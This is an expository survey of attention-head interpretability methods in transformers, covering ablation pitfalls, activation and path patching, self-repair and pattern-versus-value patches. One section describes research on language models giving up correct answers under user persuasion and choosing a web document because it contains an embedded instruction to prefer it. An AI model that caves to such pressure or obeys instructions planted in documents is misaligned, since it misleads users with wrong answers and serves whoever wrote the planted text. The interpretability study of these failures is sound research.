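In most code, the attention block first computes a separate vector zₕ for each head h, the weighted average of its values. It then joins these vectors end to end and multiplies the result by one large matrix, the output projection. This is the same as giving each head its own matrix and adding up the results:

block output = W_O¹z₁ + W_O²z₂ + … + W_O¹²z₁₂

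To remove one head, the experimenter has to zero that head's slice of the joined vector before the projection, because after the projection every coordinate is a sum over all the heads. Suppose a block has two heads and two output coordinates, and the first head writes (1, 2) and the second writes (3, −1). The block's output is (4, 1), and removing the first head should leave (3, −1). Zeroing the first coordinate of the output instead leaves (0, 1), which is not the result of removing either head.

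The mistake is easy to make because the code still runs. In GPT-2 small, the twelve 64-dimensional head vectors have 768 coordinates in total, the same number as the block's output. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) found this error in an existing implementation and measured its consequences. The task was to continue sequences of the form "w1 w2 w3 w4 . w1 w2 w3" with w4. Huang ablated each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads in both ways and recorded the drop in the log-probability of the correct word.

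The correlation between the two sets of effects was 0.057, and the five most important heads by one method had no overlap with the five by the other. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative, the correlation was 0.001 and the top fives also had no overlap. A ranking made with the faulty version therefore contains almost no information about individual heads. Huang's code includes a short test for the problem that checks whether an ablation changes exactly one slice of the projection's input.

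Many newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values. Editing a shared value vector would change several heads, but each head still has its own slice of the input to the output projection. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) zeroes heads there and computes the slice width from the projection's actual input size, so the same code works for these models.

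### Floors, ceilings and control heads

The effect of a correctly placed ablation can go unnoticed if the score can't reflect it. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of Huang's copying problems right and 0.0% of a set of simple additions. Accuracy on the additions couldn't fall, whatever Huang removed. On the copying task, removing a head could make the model much less confident without changing its top answer. The log-probability of the right answer changed in both cases, so Huang used it to choose and test heads.

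Huang chose the five heads with the largest effects on half of the copying problems, then measured their effects on the other half. Removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for heads drawn at random and 0.051 for other heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random draws of five heads had as large an effect as the chosen five. The ranking of all 144 heads was nearly the same on both halves (rank correlation 0.974).

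This shows that the five heads matter for the copying task, but they may matter just as much for other tasks. Four of them are in the first two layers, where damage could spread to almost any computation. To check, Huang subtracted each head's effect on the additions from its effect on copying. The chosen heads scored higher than random ones by a margin that chance would produce 7.8% of the time. In a larger run, planned in advance, that figure rose to 27.4%. The chosen heads in DistilGPT2 passed this test, so the doubt applies only to GPT-2 small. Huang does not claim that these heads carry out the copying.

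The study also averages the effects of removing the five heads one at a time. It never removes all five together, which could do more or less damage than the average suggests.

### Patching in both directions

Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, combined ablation with patching to find sets of heads that make a model's answer depend on how much evidence it has seen. Their prompts contain 200 symbols, each a B or a C, followed by 50 As and a cue for an answer. In Pythia-410M, they measured the logit of "various" minus the logit of "successful", neither of which is a correct answer. They studied the count effect, which is the change in this difference when the number of Bs rises from 50 to 150.

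They first ranked the model's 384 heads by a calculation that requires no intervention. For each head, they took the vector it writes at the last position and computed its dot product with the difference between the two words' unembedding vectors. A head ranks highly if this number changes a lot with the count. They then tested the leading candidates by intervention and built up a set of at most 12 heads, adding at each step the head that most improved the combined score for two tests:

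removal = 1 − |count effect after zeroing the heads| / |count effect|

recovery = 1 − |count effect − shift caused by patching| / |count effect|

For the second test, they inserted the heads' average outputs from high-count prompts into low-count runs, did the reverse, and averaged the two scores. If the count effect is 2, a patch that shifts the logit difference by 1.6 scores 0.8, and so does one that overshoots by shifting it 2.4.

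| Order of the symbols | Heads chosen | Removal | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Bs first | 1 | 0.906 | 0.974 |
| All Cs first | 12 | 0.655 | 0.759 |
| Alternating | 3 | 0.916 | 0.914 |
| Random | about 7 | 0.866 | 0.823 |

Random heads from the same layers scored below 0.08 on both tests. When Li and colleagues instead intervened on their chosen heads at the symbol positions, they removed at most 6% of the effect, so these heads act at the last token.

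Using both tests helps rule out different errors. Zeroing heads might remove the count effect only because it damages the model, whereas a patch has to move the output by the right amount in the right direction. A patch might also shift the output even though other heads would preserve the effect if the patched heads were removed. But passing both tests doesn't show that the chosen heads could produce the effect by themselves, because all other heads and MLPs keep running during a patch and the patched heads may depend on them. Li and colleagues therefore warn that recovery is not proof of a "sufficient subnetwork". Testing sufficiency would require disabling everything outside the chosen set.

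The design has two further weaknesses. First, changing the number of Bs also changes which positions hold them. Reordering the symbols with the counts fixed moved the logit difference by 0.32 to 1.85, so part of the "count effect" may be an effect of position. Second, the initial ranking favours heads that write directly towards one of the two answers. A head that only changes where another head attends, like the S-inhibition heads in IOI, would rank low and might never be tested by intervention.

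The chosen heads also matter outside the artificial prompts. Li and colleagues wrote sets of 16 short reports, such as "the item is open", and asked the model whether more of them supported one state than the other. Accuracy was 77.2% before any heads were zeroed. Zeroing eight heads selected using only symbol prompts with yes/no answers lowered it by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 points for random heads. Zeroing eight heads selected using the reports themselves lowered it by 15.2 points. Li and colleagues can't yet tell whether the heads shared between the two tasks weigh evidence or just help to write "yes" and "no".

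### Concentrated attention with almost no effect

In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) report a case in which looking for sharp attention patterns would fail to pick out the important heads. TabPFN-2.5 is a transformer that predicts values in tables, with 18 layers and, in the part they studied, three attention heads per layer. One of their test tables had three input columns, a, b and c, and the model had to predict a·b + c.

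They used normalised entropy to measure how concentrated each head's attention was. It is 0 when a head attends to a single position and 1 when it spreads its attention evenly. In the first layer, Head 0 and Head 2 both had an entropy of 0.22, but ablating Head 0 had almost no effect. Ablating Head 2 in that layer changed the predictions by 0.076 standard deviations, about five times as much as ablating either of the other two heads in any layer.

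A head can attend sharply to a position and still contribute little if what it copies from there is small, or if later layers don't use it.

Gupta and colleagues also found that ablation and patching gave different results. When they patched clean outputs into a corrupted run, all three heads restored similar amounts at their best layers, with peaks of 0.228, 0.196 and 0.228. Head 2 restored the most at layer 6, although ablating it did the most damage at layer 0. Head 0's near-zero ablation effect therefore isn't enough to dismiss it. Later heads may also have compensated for its loss.

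### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues discovered such compensation in 2022, when they knocked out all of the IOI circuit's name mover heads at once. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads had taken over. The researchers labelled the eight with the largest direct influence backup name movers. Only four of the eight closely resembled the original name movers before the knockout. They guessed that the cause was dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and so encourages redundancy.

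In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout. They replaced the outputs of whole attention layers while the model completed factual statements. In one example, disabling the attention heads of layer 18 made those of layer 20 contribute more to the answer. Late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, also lowered it less. When a middle layer was ablated, the two responses together made up for about 70% of its lost contribution.

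Rushing and Nanda extended the measurements to single heads and ordinary text. They defined a head's direct effect as the amount its output adds to the correct token's logit when nothing downstream responds, and self-repair as

self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

If ablating a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Researchers found self-repair in many later-layer heads across several model families, but its size varied widely from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect.

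Some of this compensation involves no other head. If removing a head shrinks the residual stream, the final normalisation enlarges what remains. For a scale factor S before the ablation and S′ after it,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

If the original logit is 15 and the ratio is 1.02, removing a direct effect of 0.5 changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% rescaling offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda attribute up to about 30% of self-repair to normalisation, but treat this figure as a rough guide. They recommend freezing the normalisation during ablations, or at least not replacing outputs with zeros.

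Another part of the apparent repair comes from components that oppose the head in the intact model. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by just 0.3. The small drop looks like repair, although no other component has taken over the head's function.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that most self-repair is of this kind, a standing response that an ablation merely reveals. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the effect on the answer. They set these neurons to a series of doses and measured how much each of 81 downstream components contributed:

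contribution = own + γλ

Here own and γ are constants for each component. Of the 81 components, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of the slopes were negative, meaning that the component contributed more as the upstream signal weakened. If a backup switched on only after a failure, its contribution would stay flat and then jump. Lines fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1 also predicted the results at +½ and −½ fairly well. On IOI, seven of the ten testable heads followed the same rule, all with negative slopes.

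This evidence counts against a hidden switch, at least for doses between the clean and corrupted values. Measurements in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also count against one, although the paper describes the backups as dormant. The backup name movers already contributed 0.57 directly to the logit difference in the intact model, and 1.68 after the name movers were removed. But Ahmad and colleagues studied only one task in depth, and they note that other smooth curves would fit as well as their line.

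### Patching sets of heads and measuring direct effects

Whatever causes self-repair, the measured effect of removing a head includes how later components respond. Circuit searches can often still find the head. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that if a backup restores 70% of a large effect, the remaining 30% is usually still visible. Searches are most likely to miss heads of moderate importance and heads in narrow tasks where the repair is nearly complete.

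Removing several heads together exposes the redundancy. Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers from GPT-2 small and the logit difference fell from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. Testing every combination isn't practical, since even pairs of GPT-2 small's heads number 10,296. They therefore start from a known set of heads and ask which other heads become more important without it:

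score(u) = effect of removing u after the known set − effect of removing u alone

This score ranks a documented backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that uses only the intact model. To check that the top-scoring heads compensate, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the eight highest-scoring heads at their outputs from the intact run. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 when they held eight random heads instead.

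The method depends on starting from the right set. With other sets of three heads that did similar damage, it ranked the backups no better than chance. It was also much weaker on other behaviours, where the score's rank correlation with measured repair averaged 0.12.

The alternative is to keep later components from responding and measure only the direct effect. This works well for name movers and again ranks them above the backups. But as McGrath and colleagues note, only a component at the final position can affect the next token directly. The direct effect of an S-inhibition head also leaves out its main role, which is to change the name movers' queries, so this remedy for self-repair hides heads that work by changing where other heads attend.

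### What a head-output patch can't separate

A head-output patch combines the effects of a changed attention pattern and changed values. The head in the earlier example gives weights of 0.881 and 0.119 to two positions, whose writes would add 3 and −1 to the logit difference, so it contributes 2.523 in the clean run. The contribution falls to 1.000 if the corrupted prompt evens out the weights, or if it leaves the weights alone and reduces the first write from 3 to 1.27. If the head's output vectors are also the same in both cases, everything after the head responds the same way, so no measurement of the model's output can reveal which change occurred.

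Patching a head's output also doesn't show what caused that output to change. Restoring a name mover's clean output repairs the answer whether the fault was in an S-inhibition head, a duplicate token head or the name's own representation. Patching the S-inhibition head shows that it matters too, but this measures its total effect through every route to the output and doesn't isolate its effect through the name movers' queries.

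This ambiguity arose in the attention heads that Li and colleagues examined. When they patched the attention patterns and the values separately, the values accounted for most of the effect for three of the four symbol orders. For the fourth, with all Cs first, the patterns mattered slightly more.

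## Separating where a head looks from what it copies

An experimenter can patch a head's attention weights and values separately to test whether its output changed because its attention moved or because the vectors it reads changed. A pattern-only patch, also called pattern replay, overwrites the attention weights and keeps the values. A value-only patch overwrites the values and keeps the weights. Neither patch shows why the weights changed. To find that out, the experimenter has to patch one sender's contribution to the head's query or key.

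### A two-by-two experiment

With an unpatched run and one that takes both parts from the other prompt, these two patches make four runs. Patching both parts is the same as patching the head's output, so a study that has already patched each head's output needs only two more runs per head.

The earlier example of a head that reads two positions contains all four runs, if the run with the feature removed counts as the corrupted one. Arranged by pattern and values, the head's contributions to the logit difference are:

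| | Corrupted values | Clean values |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted pattern | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| Clean pattern | 1.642 | 2.523 |

Write Y₀₀ for the result with both parts corrupted, Y₁₀ with only the pattern clean, Y₀₁ with only the values clean, and Y₁₁ with both clean. Then

pattern effect = Y₁₀ − Y₀₀ = 1.142

value effect = Y₀₁ − Y₀₀ = 0.500

interaction = Y₁₁ − Y₁₀ − Y₀₁ + Y₀₀ = 0.381

The three add up to the full effect of 2.023. Restoring the clean pattern in the corrupted run recovers 56% of this total. Corrupting only the pattern in the clean run lowers the contribution by 1.523, or 75% of the total. Both figures are correct, and they differ by the interaction.

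In factorial experiments, the "main effect" of a factor is its average effect over both settings of the other factor. Here the main effect of the pattern is 1.333, the average of 1.142 and 1.523, and the main effect of the values is 0.690. The two main effects always add up to the total, so it is easy to report a single share (66% for the pattern in this example). But each main effect includes half of the interaction, so a paper that reports main effects should report the interaction as well.

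If both separate effects are near zero and the interaction is large, the head's effect depends on restoring both the pattern and the values, for example because the clean pattern attends to a position that holds nothing useful in the corrupted run. A negative interaction can mean that either change alone recovers much of the behaviour that both recover together. It can also arise because the measure of behaviour has an upper limit. A probability can't exceed 1, so if restoring the pattern already raises it to 0.95, restoring the values as well can add only 0.05.

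Vaidyanathan and colleagues proved that the interaction between a component and the rest of the model vanishes when the output depends linearly on the residual stream between the four runs. That condition doesn't guarantee that the interaction between a head's attention pattern and its values vanishes, because the head multiplies the two before writing to the stream. In the example, the contribution to the logit difference is linear in what the head writes, but the interaction is still 0.381.

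Some studies split the change into only two terms. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) examines attention heads after experimenters inject a concept into a model's activations. Its first term applies the new attention weights to the change in values, and its second applies the change in weights to the old values. The two terms add up exactly to the total because the first includes the whole interaction. Under this convention, the values in the example account for 0.881, or 44% of the total, compared with 25% for the value-only patch.

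### Replay and freezing

Patterns also matter as a route by which earlier components influence the answer. Suppose that patching an early layer changes the output. To find out how much of this effect passes through the attention pattern of a later head, an experimenter can use either of two tests:

- **Replay.** Run the model with the upstream patch and record the later head's pattern. Then insert that pattern into an untouched run, without the upstream patch.
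- **Freezing.** Apply the upstream patch, but hold the later head's pattern at its value from the untouched run.

Replay measures what the changed pattern can do by itself. Freezing measures what the upstream patch can still do without it, so the drop caused by freezing is the part that depended on the pattern. If T is the full effect of the upstream patch, R the effect of replay and F the effect that remains under freezing, the two estimates of the pattern's share are

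replay share = R / T

freezing share = (T − F) / T

The freezing share minus the replay share is (T − R − F) / T, which is again an interaction divided by the total. In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' terms, R is the pure indirect effect through the pattern, and T − F is that effect plus the interaction.

Suppose an upstream patch changes the example head from its clean state to its corrupted one. Replay then gives the pattern a share of 75%. Freezing the pattern leaves a loss of 0.881 out of 2.023, which gives the pattern a share of only 56%.

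The gap can be much larger. If a patch writes a new word at some position and also draws the head's attention there, replay makes the head look at that position, but the word is missing, so the replay share is 0%. Freezing stops the head from reading the word, which removes the whole effect, so the freezing share is 100%. The shares are reversed when the patch influences the answer by two routes that are each enough on their own. Replay then reproduces the full effect, but freezing removes none of it because the other route still produces it.

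A low share in either test applies only to the heads whose patterns the experimenter replayed or froze. The effect may still pass through the patterns of other heads.

### How persuasion redirects attention

*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong et al., 2026) uses these tests to study why a language model gives up a correct answer when a user argues for a wrong one. The models are Llama-3 8B, Gemma-3 12B, OLMo-2 7B and Qwen3 4B. The main dataset has 489 factual questions, each with four answer options and nine appeals for a designated wrong answer. In the clean prompt, the user says "I don't have a preferred answer here." The persuasive prompt replaces that sentence with an appeal and is otherwise identical.

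When a model had answered the clean question correctly, the appeals moved it to the designated wrong answer in 30% (Gemma) to 55% (OLMo) of cases. For the patching experiments, the researchers kept only successful appeals in which the model preferred its chosen option by at least 0.10 in probability, both before and after persuasion. This left 142 (Gemma) to 483 (OLMo) pairs per model. The patching results therefore cover clear changes of answer, but not why other appeals failed.

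The researchers patched each component's clean output into the persuaded run at the last token. A component's restoration score is the average amount by which this patch increases the probability of the correct answer.

In Llama, head 24 in layer 17 scored 47.3 percentage points and the next best head scored 12.0. Gemma and OLMo also had one head far ahead of the rest. Qwen's two leading heads, both in layer 24, scored 36.1 and 28.4, but the next head scored 21.9, so Qwen's mechanism is less concentrated. Patching the two leading heads together recovered 79.7 points, more than the sum of their separate effects. Sun and colleagues call these five heads "decision heads".

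#### What the decision heads copy

A decision head's output falls into four clusters, one for each answer option. For Llama's decision head, three dimensions account for 84.5% of the output's variance. Patching only those three recovered 50.4 points, slightly more than patching the whole output. Patching all the other dimensions changed the result by −0.4 points.

These clusters could mean that the head computes the answer, or that it copies a label already present at the option it attends to. To tell which, the researchers passed the vectors at each option's tokens through the head's OV circuit and compared the result with what the head writes when the model chooses that option. In the first version of the paper, the cosine similarities in Llama were between 0.944 and 0.985 for matching options and negative for all mismatched ones. The revised version reports similarities above 0.99.

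A head that copies this faithfully will write a different answer whenever its attention moves to a different option. But the similarity doesn't show that persuasion works by moving the head's attention, because persuasion could also change the vectors at the options. Showing that it does requires an intervention on the attention pattern alone.

#### The pattern-only patch

Sun and colleagues copied each decision head's attention weights over the list of options from the clean run into the persuaded run, leaving the values unchanged. The table compares the gain from this pattern-only patch with the gain from patching the head's full output, both measured as percentage-point increases in the correct answer's probability. The last two columns give the pattern-only gain as a percentage of the full-output gain, first for the correct answer's probability and then for its logit.

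| Model | Decision head | Full output | Pattern only | Ratio, probability | Ratio, logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | Layer 17, head 24 | 47.28 | 42.10 | 89% | 95% |
| Gemma-3 12B | Layer 29, head 11 | 65.72 | 56.87 | 87% | 94% |
| OLMo-2 7B | Layer 18, head 19 | 36.42 | 27.05 | 74% | 81% |
| Qwen3 4B | Layer 24, head 29 | 28.36 | 19.93 | 70% | 79% |
| Qwen3 4B | Layer 24, head 31 | 36.10 | 28.16 | 78% | 83% |

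Restoring the attention pattern recovers most of the effect in all five heads. The share recovered is 5 to 9 percentage points higher when measured in logits than in probabilities.

The comparison omits one of the four runs, the one with clean values and the persuaded pattern, so it can't separate the effect of the values from their interaction with the pattern. The 5.2 points missing in Llama combine both, and perhaps also include the effect of changes in attention outside the list of options, which the pattern-only patch didn't restore.

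A second task produced even higher ratios. The models had to choose the best of four web documents, one of which contained an instruction to prefer it. Restoring the pattern, this time over the documents as well as the options, gave between 83% and 102% of the gain from restoring the full output. A ratio above 100% is possible if the remaining changes slightly favour the wrong answer, though the extra 2% could easily be noise.

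An appeal could have disturbed the pattern by drawing attention away from the options and towards itself, or by moving attention from one option to another. Sun and colleagues separated these effects in a further experiment, with appeals that described the wrong answer without naming it ("the Father of History" instead of "Herodotus"). They restored the clean proportions of attention among the options but kept the total attention on the list as it was in the persuaded run. This still produced 77% to 92% of the gain from restoring the full output, so the effect depends mostly on which option the head attends to.

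#### The feature that directs attention

The researchers next looked for what controls this choice. They approximated each decision head's attention scores by a product of three numbers:

sⱼ ≈ (u_k · xⱼ) × g × (u_q · x_T)

Here xⱼ is the vector at source position j and x_T is the vector at the last token. The directions u_k and u_q are fitted to the head's scores, and g depends on the model's weights. Ignoring position embeddings, the last two factors are the same for every source position. When they are positive, the head attends most to the position with the largest u_k · xⱼ. Sun and colleagues call u_k the option-routing feature. On new prompts from the main dataset, the approximation identified 75% to 80% of the three highest-scoring positions.

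To test the feature causally, they erased it from all of a decision head's keys and then added it to the key at the end of one option, where these heads mostly attend. They used each option as the target in turn, so if the intervention had no influence on the choice, the model would choose the target 25% of the time. With the feature set to eight times its usual standard deviation, Llama chose the target in 55.7% of cases, Gemma in 75.9%, OLMo in 87.7%, and Qwen, with both heads edited, in 89.5%.

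Two controls indicate that the feature acts through attention. When the researchers steered the values at the same position and kept the attention weights fixed, the models chose the target 25.0% of the time. When they added a random direction to the keys, the rate was 24.9% to 25.0%. However, eight standard deviations is a very large change. The experiment shows that the feature can redirect these heads, but not that an ordinary appeal changes the feature enough to do so.

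A weaker intervention gave similar evidence. It applied a small trained correction to the decision heads' keys and left their queries and values unchanged. On new questions, the correction raised Llama's accuracy under persuasion from 53.7% to 75.1% and OLMo's from 48.8% to 90.1%, while preserving at least 95% of the answers to clean prompts. The same correction applied to randomly chosen heads had almost no effect.

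#### Tracing the effect from earlier layers

The prompts differ only in the appeal, so the routing feature must come from it. Sun and colleagues used replay and freezing to test whether earlier layers change the answer by changing the decision heads' patterns. They compared each persuasive prompt with a version that hid the name of the wrong answer, so "Christopher Columbus was a skilled navigator" became "A person was a skilled navigator". They kept only the versions that the model answered correctly.

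The upstream patch replaced one attention layer's output at the option tokens with its output from the other prompt. Replay inserted the resulting decision-head attention patterns into an unpatched run. Freezing applied the upstream patch but held the decision heads' attention patterns fixed. The researchers ran both tests in both directions between the persuasive and anonymous prompts.

They plotted the results by layer and concluded that the decision heads' patterns carry a "substantial portion" of the upstream effect. In the three models other than Qwen, they tested one to four auxiliary heads from nearby layers. These heads carried less of the effect on their own, but adding them to the decision heads generally increased the share carried. The answer therefore depends on more than one head's attention, even in models where one head dominates the output patches.

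#### What remains unexplained

Restoring a decision head only partly undoes persuasion. When the appeals never named the wrong answer, patching the head's full output closed 67% of the gap between the clean and persuaded probabilities in Llama, 73% in Gemma and 57% in OLMo. Each of Qwen's decision heads closed about 35%. Patching only the attention patterns closed between 28% and 66%. Other heads must account for some of the rest, and the MLPs may also contribute.

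The account is also less complete for earlier heads. Sun and colleagues selected eight earlier heads in each model that attend to the appeal and affect the answer, then transferred their outputs from the persuasive prompt to the anonymous one. This closed 72% of the gap in Llama but only 12% in Gemma. Transferring outputs from the anonymous prompt to the persuasive one closed 46% in Llama and 63% in Gemma. Gemma's heads therefore undo persuasion much more effectively than they cause it, which suggests that their effect depends heavily on the state of the rest of the model.

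All these experiments use multiple-choice questions with one-letter answers. Free-form text has no list of options for a head to select from, and the paper leaves open whether the same circuit operates there.

### When the pattern and values come from different runs

A pattern-only patch combines attention weights from one prompt with values from another, a combination that may never occur naturally. In an ordinary run, the keys that determine the weights and the values that the head copies come from the same vectors, so they change together. If the combination triggers unusual behaviour in later layers, the result may not reflect how the model normally works.

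How serious the mismatch is depends on how much the values differ between the two runs. In the IOI pair that changes only the second "John", the values at the first two names are identical in both runs, so moving attention between those names creates no mismatch. Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved six IOI heads between their clean and corrupted activations and found that interactions grew roughly in proportion to the distance between the two. An experimenter can also change attention patterns gradually, since a weighted average of two patterns is still a set of positive weights that sum to one. A sudden jump in the output partway through would be a reason for suspicion.

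Prompts of different lengths cause a more basic problem, because an attention pattern recorded on one prompt has no weights for the extra tokens in the other. One solution is to patch only a stretch of text that both prompts share, as Sun and colleagues did with the list of options. Keeping the total attention on that stretch unchanged prevents the patch from taking attention away from the rest of the prompt.

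The head can also compute the new pattern itself. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, takes the keys at the image tokens from another run and recomputes one head's scores with the head's own query. The head's scores for text tokens and all its values stay the same. The resulting weights are at least ones that this query would produce from those keys, and the test isolates the keys as the cause of any effect. A separate patch in the study replaces the values and keeps the head's own attention weights.

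Other controls test whether the effect is specific. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* compares the selected heads with random heads from the same layers. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) requires a head-output patch to outperform both patches to random heads and a patch from a prompt with the same rule but different tokens. The second control is less suitable for attention patterns because they contain only positions and may be nearly the same for both prompts. A prompt whose correct option is elsewhere in the list would be a more informative source. If the head copies whatever it attends to, patching in that prompt's pattern should change the model's answer to the option at that place in the original list.

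In the first version of their paper, Sun and colleagues compared pattern-only and full-output patches on 397 examples of the document task. The pattern-only patch restored the original choice in 56% of cases and the full-output patch in 69%. The two patches had the same outcome in 76% of examples, compared with about 52% expected if their outcomes were independent. This agreement makes it unlikely that the pattern-only patch works through an unrelated side effect.

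A patch is also less likely to restore a particular answer by accident than to destroy one. A hybrid state that only disrupted the model's computation would not reliably restore the correct option out of four. The objection is stronger when a pattern-only patch lowers performance, or when it has no effect and a researcher concludes that the pattern is unimportant.

### How the share varies between behaviours

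The same tests mostly gave the opposite result for the heads that Li and colleagues found to respond to the number of Bs in a prompt. The table shows how much of the count effect each patch recovered, where 1 is full recovery.

| Order of the symbols | Pattern only | Values only |
|---|---|---|
| All Bs first | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| All Cs first | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Alternating | 0.12 | 0.92 |
| Random | 0.18 | 0.85 |

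Prompt design may explain part of the contrast with persuasion. Li and colleagues changed the symbols that the heads read, which directly changes the heads' values, whereas Sun and colleagues kept the text of the options the same. But the first two rows come from the same model and task, and there the larger effect switches from values to patterns when only the order of the symbols changes.

The two scores in each row add up to more than 1, so the effects overlap or one of the patches overshoots. For the prompts with all Bs first, the scores from the separate patches sum to 1.23, while patching the head's whole output recovered 0.97. Li and colleagues warn that the split doesn't divide the effect into additive parts.

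Steering vectors are directions added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) found that freezing all attention scores reduced the effect of steering by only 8.83% on average across three model families.

The share of a head's effect that its attention pattern carries can differ even between similar tasks in one model. Sun and colleagues tested OLMo on questions that were ambiguous until added context supplied the answer, so that changing the answer was the right response. The most important head in this test was a different one in the same layer as the decision head. Restoring its pattern over the list of options gave 59% of the gain from restoring its output, compared with 80% for the decision head under persuasion. Neither figure could have been predicted from the other, or from both heads' role in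 choosing between options, so the share has to be measured separately for each behaviour.

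## Patching a single connection between components

To find out which earlier component shifted a head's attention, an experimenter changes what the head receives from one such component and leaves what everything else receives from that component unchanged.

### What an edge is

The residual stream is a sum, so at each position a late head receives the token embedding plus the output of every earlier head and MLP. An edge is one sender's term in that sum, as received by one later component. Let δⱼ be the sender's output at position j in the corrupted run minus its output there in the clean run. Patching the edge in the clean run changes the receiver's input at position j from xⱼ to xⱼ + δⱼ, while all other components still receive xⱼ.

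An attention head uses its input in three ways, so each sender has three edges into it. With normalisation set aside, the earlier formulas for attention scores and head outputs give the effect of each:

| Edge into the head's | What the patch changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Query at position i | The scores sᵢⱼ for every source j, by δᵢᵀ · W_QK · xⱼ | What the head would copy from each position |
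| Key at position j | The scores sᵢⱼ for every destination i that can see j, by xᵢᵀ · W_QK · δⱼ | What the head would copy from each position |
| Value at position j | What the head copies from j, by W_OV · δⱼ | The attention pattern |

A query or key edge can affect a head's output only through the head's attention pattern, and a value edge only through what the head copies. If patching a query or key edge adds the same amount to every score in a row, the softmax weights don't change and the patch has no effect. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) therefore measures a sender's influence on a head's attention by how much the sender's contribution to the scores varies across source positions.

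Grouped-query attention, used in the model that *HydraHead* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) modifies, complicates this slightly. Editing a shared key changes the attention of every head that uses it, so to patch one head's key edge, the code has to give that head its own copy of the key.

The number of edges depends on how finely the experimenter divides the model. GPT-2 small has 11,611 edges if each head has a single input, and 32,491 if each head has separate query, key and value inputs. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) gives 32,923, which matches the second count plus the 432 links from each head's query, key and value to its own output.

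### Path patching

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching in their 2022 study of indirect object identification. To test whether a sender affects the queries of a set of receiving heads, they ran the model four times, twice in the first step:

1. Run the model on the clean and the corrupted prompt, and store every head's output in both runs.
2. Run the clean prompt again with the sender's output replaced by its corrupted value. Hold all other heads at their clean outputs, but let MLPs and normalisation recompute.
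3. During that run, record the queries that the receivers compute from the altered stream, and discard everything else.
4. Run the clean prompt a last time with the sender back at its clean output. Insert the recorded queries, let everything after the receivers recompute, and measure the logit difference.

Step 2 blocks every route from the sender to the receivers that passes through another head, and step 4 blocks every route from the sender to the output that avoids the receivers' queries. This leaves only the sender's influence on those queries and its downstream effects.

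Because the MLPs recompute in step 2, the test covers slightly more than one edge. If the sender changes an MLP's output and a receiver reads that output, the recorded query includes the change. A strict edge patch would hold the MLPs fixed too and add only δ to the receiver's input. The two tests can give different results for the same pair of heads, so a paper needs to state which one it used.

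### Nodes, edges and paths

Patching a node changes a component's output for all its readers, and patching an edge changes it for one reader. Patching a path fixes the whole route from input to output, so the receiver's altered output also reaches only the next component on the route. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, explain the difference with a network of two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its result to the stream:

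output = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x appears four times, once for each path. Giving each appearance its own label makes it possible to change one path and leave the others alone:

output = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

Patching the node f₀ means using the corrupted input for both x₁ and x₃. Patching the edge from f₀ to f₁ means using the corrupted input for x₃ only. In this network that edge lies on a single path, but with a third layer it would lie on two, because f₁ would feed both the new layer and the output.

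Each added attention layer or MLP doubles the number of paths. GPT-2 small has 12 of each, which gives 2²⁴, or about 17 million, paths even if each attention layer counts as one component. Researchers therefore test chosen groups of paths. Researchers in causal inference call the result a path-specific effect.

The effects of a sender's edges would add up to the effect of its node if everything after the sender were linear. Attention is not linear, so the effects need not add up even when only one head reads the sender. If one sender writes the feature removed in the earlier two-position example, patching its key edge gives the pattern effect and patching its value edge gives the value effect. These sum to −2.404, but patching the node gives −2.023. Adding the effects of edges along a chain causes a different error, because the edge from A to B and the edge from B to C both include the effect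 of the route A → B → C, which is then counted twice.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues ran into this problem when testing the standard account of induction heads in a two-layer model without MLPs. In that account, an induction head's query and value depend on the token at their own position, while its key depends on a previous token head in the first layer. The researchers left the routes named in the account unchanged, fed unrelated text into the other routes through two induction heads, and measured how much the loss on each token changed. A score of 100% means the loss did not change, and 0% means it changed as much as when every route through the two heads carried unrelated text.

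| Input tested | First version | Refined version |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 64.1% | 86.2% |
| Query | 48.7% | 72.6% |
| Key | 53% | 55.8% |
| All three together | 28.2% | 48.6% |

The refined version also lets the first-layer heads pass on information about the same token or, for the key, the previous token. This helped the query and value a lot but the key very little, so the key probably also uses text from further back.

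In the first version, the unexplained shares for the three inputs add up to about 134%, yet testing all three together leaves 72% unexplained. This is partly because the score uses the absolute change in loss. If one altered input raises the loss on a token and another lowers it, both changes count as errors when the inputs are tested separately, but they partly cancel when the inputs are tested together.

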